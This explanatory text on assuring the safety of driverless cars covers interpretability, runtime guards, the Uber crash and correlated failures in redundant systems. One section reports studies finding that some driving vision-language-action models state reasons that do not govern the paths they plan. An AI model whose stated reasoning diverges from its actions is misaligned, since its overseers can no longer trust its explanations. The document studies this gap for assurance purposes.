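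Suppose a tool finds a unit that is active in every test image containing a pedestrian and inactive in all the others. The engineer now knows that the network reports a pedestrian because this unit is active. But the only evidence that the unit will be active for the next pedestrian is that it was active for those in the test images. To justify the output on new images, the engineer would have to understand how the earlier layers activate the unit and why that process works for people in general.

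The tool could still help engineers find faults. If it showed that the unit responded to crosswalk stripes, they would know which images to add to the training data. Finding a bad reason this way is much easier than proving that all the reasons are good.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Some newer driving networks write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they output a path. These *vision-language-action models* combine camera images, text and driving in one system. If the sentence really determined the path, an engineer could check the reason for the path in plain English.

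In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much four models' stated reasons affect their planned paths. They kept the images the same, rewrote each model's stated reason and measured how far the path moved. To allow for the effect of wording alone, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

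In the model that responded most consistently, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the stated decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning had about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had about 16%. These two models needed some text, but its content had little effect on how they drove.

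The researchers then left the text alone and checked whether the path ended on the side the model had named:

| Model | Scenes in which it named left or right | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |

AutoVLA's words usually matched its path, even though changing the words hardly affected the path. This may be because the model also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both. The Alpamayo models' words matched their paths no more often than chance, but the test may be unfair to them. They often described small nudges around an obstacle, and on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up to the right of where it started.

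When the researchers erased the object a model had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned it. This suggests that the text depends on what the cameras record. But the path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

Earlier tests found similar gaps. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without written reasoning. According to Manalu and colleagues, the models could still plan well without the reasoning or even the images, but planned worse without the other information supplied as text. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites work in which badly corrupted images hardly changed a planner's path, while changes to the car's reported speed changed it a lot. Such a planner can score well on recorded drives because a car usually keeps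 doing what it was already doing.

Training can improve the match between a model's stated reasons and its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a model trained on examples in the ordinary way gave reasons consistent with its actions in only 27.7% of cases. A training method called Pinocchio achieved the highest overall consistency of the methods compared, and made the predicted paths only about 5% less accurate.

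Even if a network's stated reasons always matched the path it chose, it could still fail to detect a pedestrian. The explanation "continuing because the road is clear" would then accurately describe why the network chose its path, but the road would not be clear and the path would be wrong. An engineer could discover the error only by checking the road itself.

### When one network does everything

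A single network that does the whole job of driving, like Tesla's, is called *end-to-end*. In a car with separate stages, engineers can compare the local model with a recording of the street. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, perception failed. If the model includes her but the car didn't brake, the fault is in prediction, planning or control. In an end-to-end network, engineers cannot easily tell which kind of failure occurred, or whether retraining has fixed it.

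They also lose the terms they need to state a safety property. Cheng and colleagues could require a low leftward speed when a vehicle was on the left because their network had inputs describing that vehicle. For an end-to-end network, the same requirement would begin "for every set of pixels that shows a vehicle on the left", which again requires the missing specification.

Developers can train the network to also report the objects it detects. This helps them find faults, but it does not prove that the driving depends on the report. The network could report a pedestrian correctly and still fail to brake. Manalu and colleagues had to leave out one model, OmniDrive, because its path did not depend on its written reasoning.

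There is still a good argument for removing the boundaries. A local model with fixed categories discards whatever its designers didn't think to include, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder. An end-to-end network can use all the information in the images, so it might drive better and more safely, but its safety would be harder to show.

### Human drivers are opaque too

People trust human drivers without examining how their brains work, so one could ask why a neural network should have to give reasons for its output. A driving examiner watches a new driver for perhaps half an hour and learns nothing about how the driver's neurons recognise a pedestrian.

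A driving examiner can trust a new driver without understanding how the driver's brain works, but that trust rests on much more than a half-hour test. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and the death rate over those miles includes people who passed similar tests. Their record is good evidence about the new driver, who has the same kind of eyes and brain. There is no comparable record for a neural network that engineers retrained last month.

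A neural network's weakness is present in every car in the fleet, so it can endanger many more people than one human driver's weakness can. Driver licensing is meant only to admit drivers of roughly human ability, so a similar process could not show that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

A fleet can eventually build its own safety record, as Waymo has for injuries. The network's opacity then matters less for the outcomes the record covers, but it still matters for deaths, which are too rare to measure yet, and for each new version of the software.

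### Whether careful training can earn trust

The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the *trustworthiness perspective*, is that the network itself can be made trustworthy. Under this view, engineers would identify the hazards, write requirements to deal with them, and collect enough good training data to cover them all.

The amount of testing required makes this view more plausible than the phrase "ultra-high dependability" suggests. A car that meets a potentially fatal emergency every 100,000 miles can fail in one out of about 900 and still match human drivers, so 2,700 representative emergencies without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence. A car 100 times safer would need 270,000. A company with a large fleet and a good simulator could reach both numbers.

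Bensalem and colleagues also favour statistical evidence. They doubt that a perfect network exists for any real task, because failures are too easy to find. They aim instead for a guaranteed limit on the probability of failure, weighting each input by how often it occurs in use. As in scenario testing, the weights for rare emergencies are uncertain. Engineers also need the correct answer for every input they test, and a simulator supplies it only for the situations it generates.

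Good training data does not guarantee a safe network. Cheng and colleagues checked that their highway data contained no examples of dangerous leftward moves, then trained several networks on that data. When a vehicle was on the left, the highest leftward speed each network could suggest ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all the networks met the safety requirement. The researchers found this through formal verification, which was possible because the networks were small and the requirement was exact.

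Bloomfield and Rushby consider careful training good practice but do not think it is yet an adequate basis for trusting the local model. They treat the two views as ends of a spectrum, on which an assessor decides how much credit to give the network. For example, an assessor might accept that it fails in at most one emergency in 1,000. That failure rate would be enough to match human drivers in the example above, but for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, something outside the network would have to catch about 89 of every 90 failures.

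## Guarding a neural network with conventional software

The component that catches those failures could be much simpler than the network it checks. Finding a good path through traffic is hard, but checking that a proposed path stays clear of every known object takes only geometry and basic physics, so engineers can write the check as conventional software and verify it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, therefore recommend treating a car's neural networks as untrusted black boxes and checking their output while the car drives. They concede that the guard may need AI too, because perceiving a street without it is difficult.

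Aircraft such as the Boeing 777 already carry guards of this kind. The 777 has a complex flight controller and a simpler one, based on the older 747's, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that this approach assumes the controller is the most complicated part of the system. In a driverless car, perception is more complicated, and if it produces a wrong description of the street, a simple controller will still steer by that description.

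### Main driver, checker and fallback

Salako and Muhammad describe a reference design in which a checker judges each path that the main driver's neural networks propose. A selector then passes on the main driver's commands, rejects them or hands control to a fallback.

If the checker rejected every dangerous path and the fallback always worked, even a terrible main driver could not hurt anyone, though the car would stop too often to be useful as a taxi. The maker would therefore need strong evidence only for the checker, the selector and the fallback, which are much smaller than the networks.

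How well a conventional software guard works depends on what information it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, its *geofence*. Suppose the aircraft flies at 50 metres per second and needs 500 metres to turn. The guard takes control 500 metres before the boundary, plus a margin for navigation error, and turns the aircraft back. It needs only the aircraft's position and speed, which a conventional navigation system supplies, so engineers can verify the guard without knowing how the AI flies.

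A car has boundaries too, but they surround pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans, and most of them move. The guard must find these boundaries before it can enforce them. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own fenced track. On an ordinary street, the guard must either use the main system's local model or have its own sensors.

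### A proof about the objects in the local model

The best-known rule for a guard that uses the local model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes its aim as a set of mathematical rules that provably prevent collisions if cars comply with them. The rule for following another car sets a minimum distance:

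d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the car behind accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at only b.

Suppose one car is following another and both are travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second reaction time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum safe distance between them is about 22 metres. An engineer can verify code that calculates this distance, so the guard could reliably stop a network from tailgating a car that is in the local model.

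But the numbers in the formula have to be right. If the car behind is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the car in front still has a dry road, the minimum distance rises to about 99 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that probably nobody would want to use a car that always allowed for the worst conditions. Cars that obey the rules can also end up in danger when their surroundings change, for example if they are a safe distance apart on a dry road that suddenly turns icy. *Vision Zero* (2019) states that the mathematical guarantee also requires everyone involved to follow the rules.

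A more basic limit is that the guard can only check a speed against the objects that perception has detected. If perception misses the pedestrian who steps out from between two vans, the local model contains an empty lane, with perhaps a car 60 metres ahead. The guard calculates that the distance to that car is ample and approves 30 mph. The taxi will then hit the pedestrian even if every line of the guard's code is correct.

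Bloomfield and Rushby make this objection to RSS and to two similar systems, Safety Force Field and REDriver, which checks paths against Chinese traffic law. All three can catch bad planning, but they can't protect someone who is missing from the local model they share with the main system.

### Eight arrangements

A guard with its own simple sensors, such as radar-based automatic emergency braking, can avoid this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight ways to combine such a *backup guard* with an *action guard*, which checks planned paths against a local model. They call a component *assured* if engineers can justify a strong claim about it.

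| | Arrangement | What it protects against | What stays unassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks alone | Only what the networks handle themselves | The whole car |
| 2 | Networks and a backup guard | Hazards that the backup's simple sensors can detect | The networks, and any hazard the backup doesn't cover |
| 3 | Networks and an action guard that share a local model | Dangerous plans, if the local model is right | The local model, and therefore the guard and the whole car |
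| 4 | Networks and both guards | Dangerous plans, and hazards the backup can detect | The local model, the action guard, and any hazard the backup doesn't cover |
| 5 | Networks and an action guard with its own AI perception | Some objects that the main perception misses | Both local models, and therefore the guard and the whole car |
| 6 | Two different AI perception systems that build one local model, and an action guard | Some mistakes that only one perception system makes | The local model and action guard have only weak assurance |
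| 7 | Arrangement 6 and a backup guard | The same mistakes, and hazards the backup can detect | Anything the backup doesn't cover has only weak assurance |
| 8 | Arrangement 7 with several backup guards, and a detector that picks the right one for the current conditions | The same hazards, with fewer false alarms and gentler interventions | Anything that none of the backups covers has only weak assurance |

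Only the arrangements with a backup guard offer strong assurance, and only against dangers the backup can handle. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories, many of which braking for an obstacle ahead would not address. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency-braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against side-on collisions at intersections. The guard has to detect the danger in time and choose the right response, even if it need not recognise every way a crash can begin because a car's only emergency responses are braking and swerving.

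The action guard is useful even though nobody can fully assure it, because it can reduce how often the backup has to act. Nuclear power stations use a similar series of protections. A limitation system tries to bring the reactor back within safe limits before the shutdown system has to stop it, because a shutdown is disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A radar-based backup would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A cautious action guard with its own perception could have moved the car into the next lane well before that.

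The main driving system also has to avoid triggering the backup unnecessarily. A safe manoeuvre that passes close to a parked truck might set off the emergency brakes, so the planner has to choose a different one. The layers therefore can't be designed in isolation, even though the safety argument depends on the differences between them.

The several backup guards in the last arrangement build on a proposal in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* to divide the operational design domain into small regions and prove safety separately for each, with limits suited to it. A radar that triggers emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a guard for fast roads would sense further ahead and slow the vehicle earlier. With separate limits, the vehicle doesn't have to keep the icy-road distance everywhere, but the maker needs strong evidence that the detector will register when the road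 turns icy.

### Needless braking

Jackson and colleagues want a guard to be *sensitive*, preventing collisions over a wide range of normal conditions, and *tolerant*, intervening only when necessary. They also want it to be *verifiable*, or simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. They argue that a conventional guard for a car is unlikely to have all three properties.

A very simple guard could brake whenever more than 10% of its laser measurements came back from within the stopping distance. It would miss a motorcycle that covered only 8% of the view. Engineers could lower the threshold to catch the motorcycle, but then falling snow would trigger the brakes on an empty road. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it might be too complicated to verify.

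False alarms matter because a guard makes so many checks. At ten checks a second and 30 mph, it makes 1,200 per mile. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car will intervene needlessly about once every

1,000,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 830 miles

Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, so a guard this good would brake for no reason about 4,800 times a week. To reduce that to once every 100,000 miles per car, the guard would have to raise no more than one false alarm in 120 million checks.

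Some of these interventions could be fatal, because a car behind may not stop in time. Suppose the target is one death per billion miles. With a needless intervention every 830 miles, meeting that target requires that at most one in 1.2 million of them be fatal, even if the guard never misses a real danger.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the guard brake only after several alarms in a row. If errors in successive checks were independent, a guard that raised a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would raise two in a row only once in a million. But a metal plate in the road may produce the same misleading radar reflection at every check. Each extra check also delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres.

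Bloomfield and colleagues found both kinds of error in a test of a driverless golf cart. The cart had a lidar safety monitor that could override the main system when something came too close, including in the camera's blind spot. In a small test room, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the blind spot or misjudged its distance. The cart's vision system sometimes judged an object to be too close when it was at a safe, fixed distance. One such error forced a complete stop, because the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped. These problems had not appeared in a purely virtual test of the same cart. The researchers suggested waiting for several brake signals in a row before braking.

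### The Uber crash

Uber's engineers had programmed their test cars to wait one second before emergency braking. The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 spent most of the last 1.2 seconds before impact in that waiting period. The NTSB traced the crash to a chain of design decisions, an inattentive safety driver, and poor oversight by Uber.

The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her. The software kept changing its label for her, using labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". This did more harm than a single wrong label would have, because the software predicted an object's path from its previous positions but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After each change, it usually treated her as a new object that was standing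 still.

When a label lasted long enough, the software assigned her a goal typical of that kind of object, such as continuing along the next lane. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross the road only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it. Three-tenths of a second later, the woman was fully in the car's path and steering could no longer avoid her. This met Uber's definition of an emergency, because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³.

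In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay also gave the safety driver time to take over, although no alert sounded when it began. Uber told investigators it had worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent this one, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up only about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

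Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough. Because of the limit on how fast braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it could have slowed by only about 8 mph, or about 16 mph under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later. Braking earlier would have helped much more, but the software needed to predict her path to do that.

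The car, a Volvo, already had a backup guard. Its factory-fitted emergency braking used its own radar and camera and could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation favoured the system by assuming ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The real car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could brake for pedestrians. Even so, the result is reasonable evidence that the backup would have helped.

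According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two companies had considered the systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between commands from Volvo's system and Uber's. Either braking system might have worked well alone, but the combination created a new problem.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system should have priority in each situation, and kept Volvo's braking switched on. It also removed the one-second delay and had the software keep an object's history when its label changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, it identified the pedestrian from 88 metres away and would have begun braking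 more than four seconds before impact. Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so the rerun is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

### How often the guard may miss

Suppose the main system would cause one fatal crash per million miles without a guard, and the target is one per billion. The guard can then miss at most one in 1,000 dangerous failures.

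By the rule of three, the guard must catch 3,000 failures without missing any to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one in 1,000. The main system fails only once per million miles, so collecting 3,000 failures takes three billion miles. Testing the whole car directly against the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per mile takes the same distance (3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ miles).

The two distances will be equal whatever the main system's failure rate. Let m be the number of dangerous failures per mile and g the fraction the guard may miss, so that the target is m × g. The test needs 3 ÷ g failures, and each takes 1 ÷ m miles to appear:

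3 ÷ g × 1 ÷ m = 3 ÷ (m × g) = 3 ÷ target

A better main system allows the guard to miss a larger fraction of failures, but it also makes those failures rarer, so the test takes just as long. If testers wait for failures to occur naturally, adding a guard may make the car far safer without shortening the test.

Engineers can avoid the wait by staging failures. On a test track, they could disable the main system's braking and drive the car towards a dummy 3,000 times, which would take 60 days at 50 runs a day. But the result applies to real traffic only if the dummies are as easy for the guard to detect as the people the main system misses. Those people may be hard for both systems to detect, for instance in fog.

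Engineers could also test the guard with an earlier version of the main system that failed more often. If that version failed once every 10,000 miles, 30 million miles of driving would produce 3,000 failures. These would probably include many easy-to-catch failures that later versions no longer make, so the test could overstate how well the guard would work with those later versions.

The other way out is to understand the guard well enough to trust it before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that some guards can be so simple and so well checked that engineers can justify a high probability that they contain no faults at all. Suppose that probability is 99.9%. A faultless guard never misses, so even if a faulty one missed everything, the expected rate of fatal crashes would be at most

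10⁻⁶ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹ per mile

This figure does not require a long test. An assessor with somewhat weaker evidence could use conservative Bayesian inference to combine that evidence with a test of moderate length. An assessor could plausibly have such confidence in a geofence guard. A car's guard is faultless in this sense only if its sensors also detect every person it must protect, and proving its code correct does not show that they do.

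### Making the main system supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose a guard that does no perception of its own. The main system must send it evidence that the lane ahead is clear, which the guard only checks. Each lidar measurement shows that nothing blocked the laser beam before the point that reflected it. The main system removes the reflections it attributes to snow and passes on the rest. The lidar digitally signs its measurements, so a faulty main system can leave some out but cannot alter them.

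The guard then checks three things:

- Every point lies beyond the stopping distance.
- The points reach across the whole width and height of the lane.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

If perception misses a pedestrian standing in the lane, the laser beams that hit her still come back early. The guard can then reject the plan without engineers having to define a pedestrian, either because the main system includes the resulting points and they are too close, or because it omits them and leaves a gap.

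Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The guard let the car proceed through the confetti when the way was clear. When the researchers made the main software wrongly discard the cables as snow, the guard rejected the plan. The guard had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the evidence. The researchers proved the guard's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometrical argument for up to 100 points.

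The guard cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, thin object can fit between the points. The guard also stops the car on an empty road if a fault keeps the main system from assembling good evidence.

The check covers only the lane as it is now. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second can get from the kerb to a metre inside the lane in 0.7 seconds, in which time a car at 30 mph travels about 9 metres. To protect her before she steps out, the guard would have to predict her movement, which would bring back much of the complexity that the design removes.

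### What a guard's log has to record

Once cars are in service, the guard's record becomes evidence. A guard can err by missing a dangerous path or by rejecting a safe one, but a log may record only that an error occurred. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad showed that such a log can lead an assessor to claim far too much, even with a conservative method.

In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the guard makes at most about one error in nine billion checks. The log's lack of detail does not matter until the guard makes an error, because there are no errors to classify. Suppose the guard makes its first error after about 900 billion checks. The table shows roughly how many more error-free checks it needs before the assessor can again be 95% confident in the same claim. The mileage figures are based on ten checks a second at 30 mph.

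| What the assessor knows about the error | Further checks needed | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it happened | 10 billion | 8 million |
| Whether it was a miss or a false alarm | 10 trillion | 8 billion |

More knowledge leads to a stricter result because the assessor does not know how a good guard's rare errors divide between false alarms and misses. In the worst case, nearly all of them are false alarms, so a recorded miss would be strong evidence against the guard being good. A record of only "one error" would be weaker evidence, since a good guard could quite easily have produced one false alarm.

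The second row assumes that even the best guard makes each kind of error at some tiny rate. If the assessor cannot justify that assumption, no amount of further driving will restore the lost confidence.

If a log counts errors but doesn't record their types, an assessor can get a cautious answer by calculating the confidence for every possible mix of errors and using the lowest. For two errors, the possibilities are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each.

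The exact numbers matter less than the thousandfold difference between them. Salako and Muhammad have not linked errors per check to crashes per mile. Their main calculation also treats successive checks as independent, although ten checks in one second will usually involve the same scene. When they allowed for doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence first rose and then fell as the error-free record grew longer. This happens because a bad guard can also go a very long time without an error if conditions stay easy.

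### Guards in current designs

The layer that checks paths in Waymo's cars also uses AI, so Bloomfield and Rushby would not regard it as an assured guard, however well it works in practice. How much this layer protects against missed pedestrians depends on whether it has its own perception or relies on what the main network detects.

Mobileye designed RSS as a "safety seal" on a driverless car's decisions. *Vision Zero* adapts it into a preventive braking system meant to keep human-driven cars out of dangerous situations. Engineers can inspect the RSS rule, but its protection still depends on how well the car perceives its surroundings. Uber's revised test car combined its own driving software with Volvo's emergency braking, which gave it a backup with separate sensors. Such a backup may not be entirely conventional software, since some emergency-braking systems also use neural networks to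 interpret sensor data.

Tesla's single network is the hardest to guard from outside because it does not have to produce a local model that an action guard could use. A radar backup would require Tesla to add hardware to its camera-only robotaxis. Jackson and colleagues' guard would not fit the single-network design because it requires a main system that can assemble explicit evidence for its plan.

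Popov and colleagues note that there are many safety concepts for perception and planning, including dedicated monitors, and that none guarantees freedom from accidents.

### Stopping and asking for help

When a guard rejects a path, the fallback has to provide a better one. For a car this usually means stopping, which may be dangerous in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing. A stopped car can also endanger people without hitting them. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents, reported by the city of San Francisco, in which robotaxis obstructed emergency responders.

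The fallback also needs information about the road. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 30 mph takes nearly seven seconds and 45 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² takes two seconds and 13 metres but gives the driver behind much less time to react. To stop gently, the fallback needs data showing that 45 metres of road are clear, but it may have taken over because perception had failed. Pulling over also requires a free space at the kerb. The main system can prepare a stopping path in advance, but the path becomes unreliable within seconds as other road users move.

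Some companies also have remote staff who advise a car when its software cannot determine how to proceed. They can help a car that has stopped behind a fallen tree, but they are too slow for emergencies. If a worker takes five seconds to study the images and reply, a car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in that time. Remote staff also cannot help when the perception system misses a pedestrian, because the software detects nothing that would trigger a request for advice.

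Remote staff can introduce errors, as one did when a Waymo car in Austin requested help with a school bus. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and requests help once every 500 miles, and the staff answer wrongly once in 1,000 times. Eight of the 8,000 answers it received each week would be wrong. A guard could reject some of the dangerous answers, but to reject the one in Austin, it would have had to recognise the bus's signals itself.

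## Why backup systems fail together

A backup is only useful if it works when the main system fails. Suppose a car has two systems for detecting pedestrians, each of which misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either system detects someone. If the two systems failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. A maker could then show that the car meets a very strict target by testing two fairly ordinary systems.

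The multiplication works only if the two systems fail *independently*, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a pedestrian the first has missed than it is to miss anyone else. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Almost any detector is more likely to miss a person in dark clothes on a wet night than one in daylight. A pedestrian the first system misses is therefore probably a hard case, so the second system is more likely than usual to miss her too.

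### Two systems and the same hard cases

Suppose 1% of encounters are hard. Each system misses 1% of the pedestrians in hard encounters and nobody in the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Even if nothing else connects the two systems' failures, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

This is one in a million, a hundred times higher than multiplying the two systems' failure rates would give. The backup still catches 99% of the main system's misses, so it is well worth having. The table shows what happens when the same failures are spread over more or fewer encounters.

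| Share of encounters that are hard | Share of those each system misses | Each system fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An engineer who tested each system separately would measure the same failure rate in every row, even though the backup is highly effective in the first row and useless in the last.

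### The variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule for NASA. They imagined all the programs that people might write to the same specification. The difficulty of a situation x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail in it. When two teams work without any contact, each in effect draws one program at random, so the chance that both programs fail in situation x is θ(x)². Averaging over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

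P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the square of the average failure probability, which is the result of multiplying the two programs' average failure probabilities. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative. In the example with 1% hard encounters, the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is 99 × 10⁻⁸, so nearly all the joint failures come from the variance. The two programs fail independently only if every situation is equally difficult.

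*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example with five situations and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. In the example they fail together 0.37% of the time, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

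These figures are averages over all the pairs that teams might have produced. A particular pair could do much better, for example if one system missed only cyclists and the other only children, but engineers would have to know where each system fails to know that. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands make a pair that fails once in a million, so engineers have to measure the pair.

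### Making the designs different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance can be negative, so two different designs could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose a camera system misses 1% of pedestrians in glare, a radar system misses 1% of those standing beside large metal objects, and each condition applies to 1% of encounters. Each system again fails once in 10,000 encounters. If glare and metal never coincide, the systems never fail together. If they coincide only by chance, in 0.01% of encounters, both systems fail once in 100 million encounters. But if half of the encounters with glare also involve metal, perhaps because the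 low sun shines along a street of parked vans, both fail once in two million.

Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in one set of experimental programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. They also warn against choosing a backup only because it is different, since a pair with a very different but much less reliable second system can be less reliable than two systems of the better kind.

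### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, and six versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

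Voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 700 per million inputs to 40. If three versions of average quality had failed independently, the rate would have been only about 1.5 per million.

The result caused a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent this use of several program versions, and three of his former students. They blamed casual programming and inadequate testing, and said their own experiment at UCLA had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They had claimed only that independence failed for this problem. They added that a later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of their critics took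 part, had reached the same conclusion.

The critics may be right that a more disciplined process would have left fewer faults, but those faults would not necessarily have been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which produced 48 acceptable programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had failures, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to calculate the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

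Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. Bloomfield and colleagues report a larger benefit from earlier experiments, including a programming competition with thousands of entrants. In those experiments, adding a second, different program typically reduced failures by a factor of 10 to 100. If two programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands failed independently, adding the second would reduce failures by a factor of 10,000.

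Aircraft makers have drawn different conclusions from this. Airbus uses flight software developed by separate teams in the A320 and its successors, but certification did not depend on the benefit of separate development. Boeing decided against using separate teams for the 777 because keeping them apart would have restricted the conversations that help engineers find errors in the requirements.

### Vision networks and sensors

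Neural networks trained for the same task also tend to make mistakes on the same images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights. Even the most different networks had an error correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they occur on the same images.

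For two systems with the same failure probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is one in 10,000 and ρ is 0.6, both systems fail together in about one in 17,000 cases, so the backup prevents only 40% of the failures. In the example with 1% hard encounters, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures a hundred times more frequent than they would be if the systems failed independently. A correlation that looks negligible in an ordinary test can therefore account for most joint failures.

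Gottschalk and colleagues used handwritten characters and other small images, so their 0.6 is not an estimate for street scenes. They reduced the average correlation to zero with a special training method, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for using different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the result still fell well short of what independent systems would achieve.

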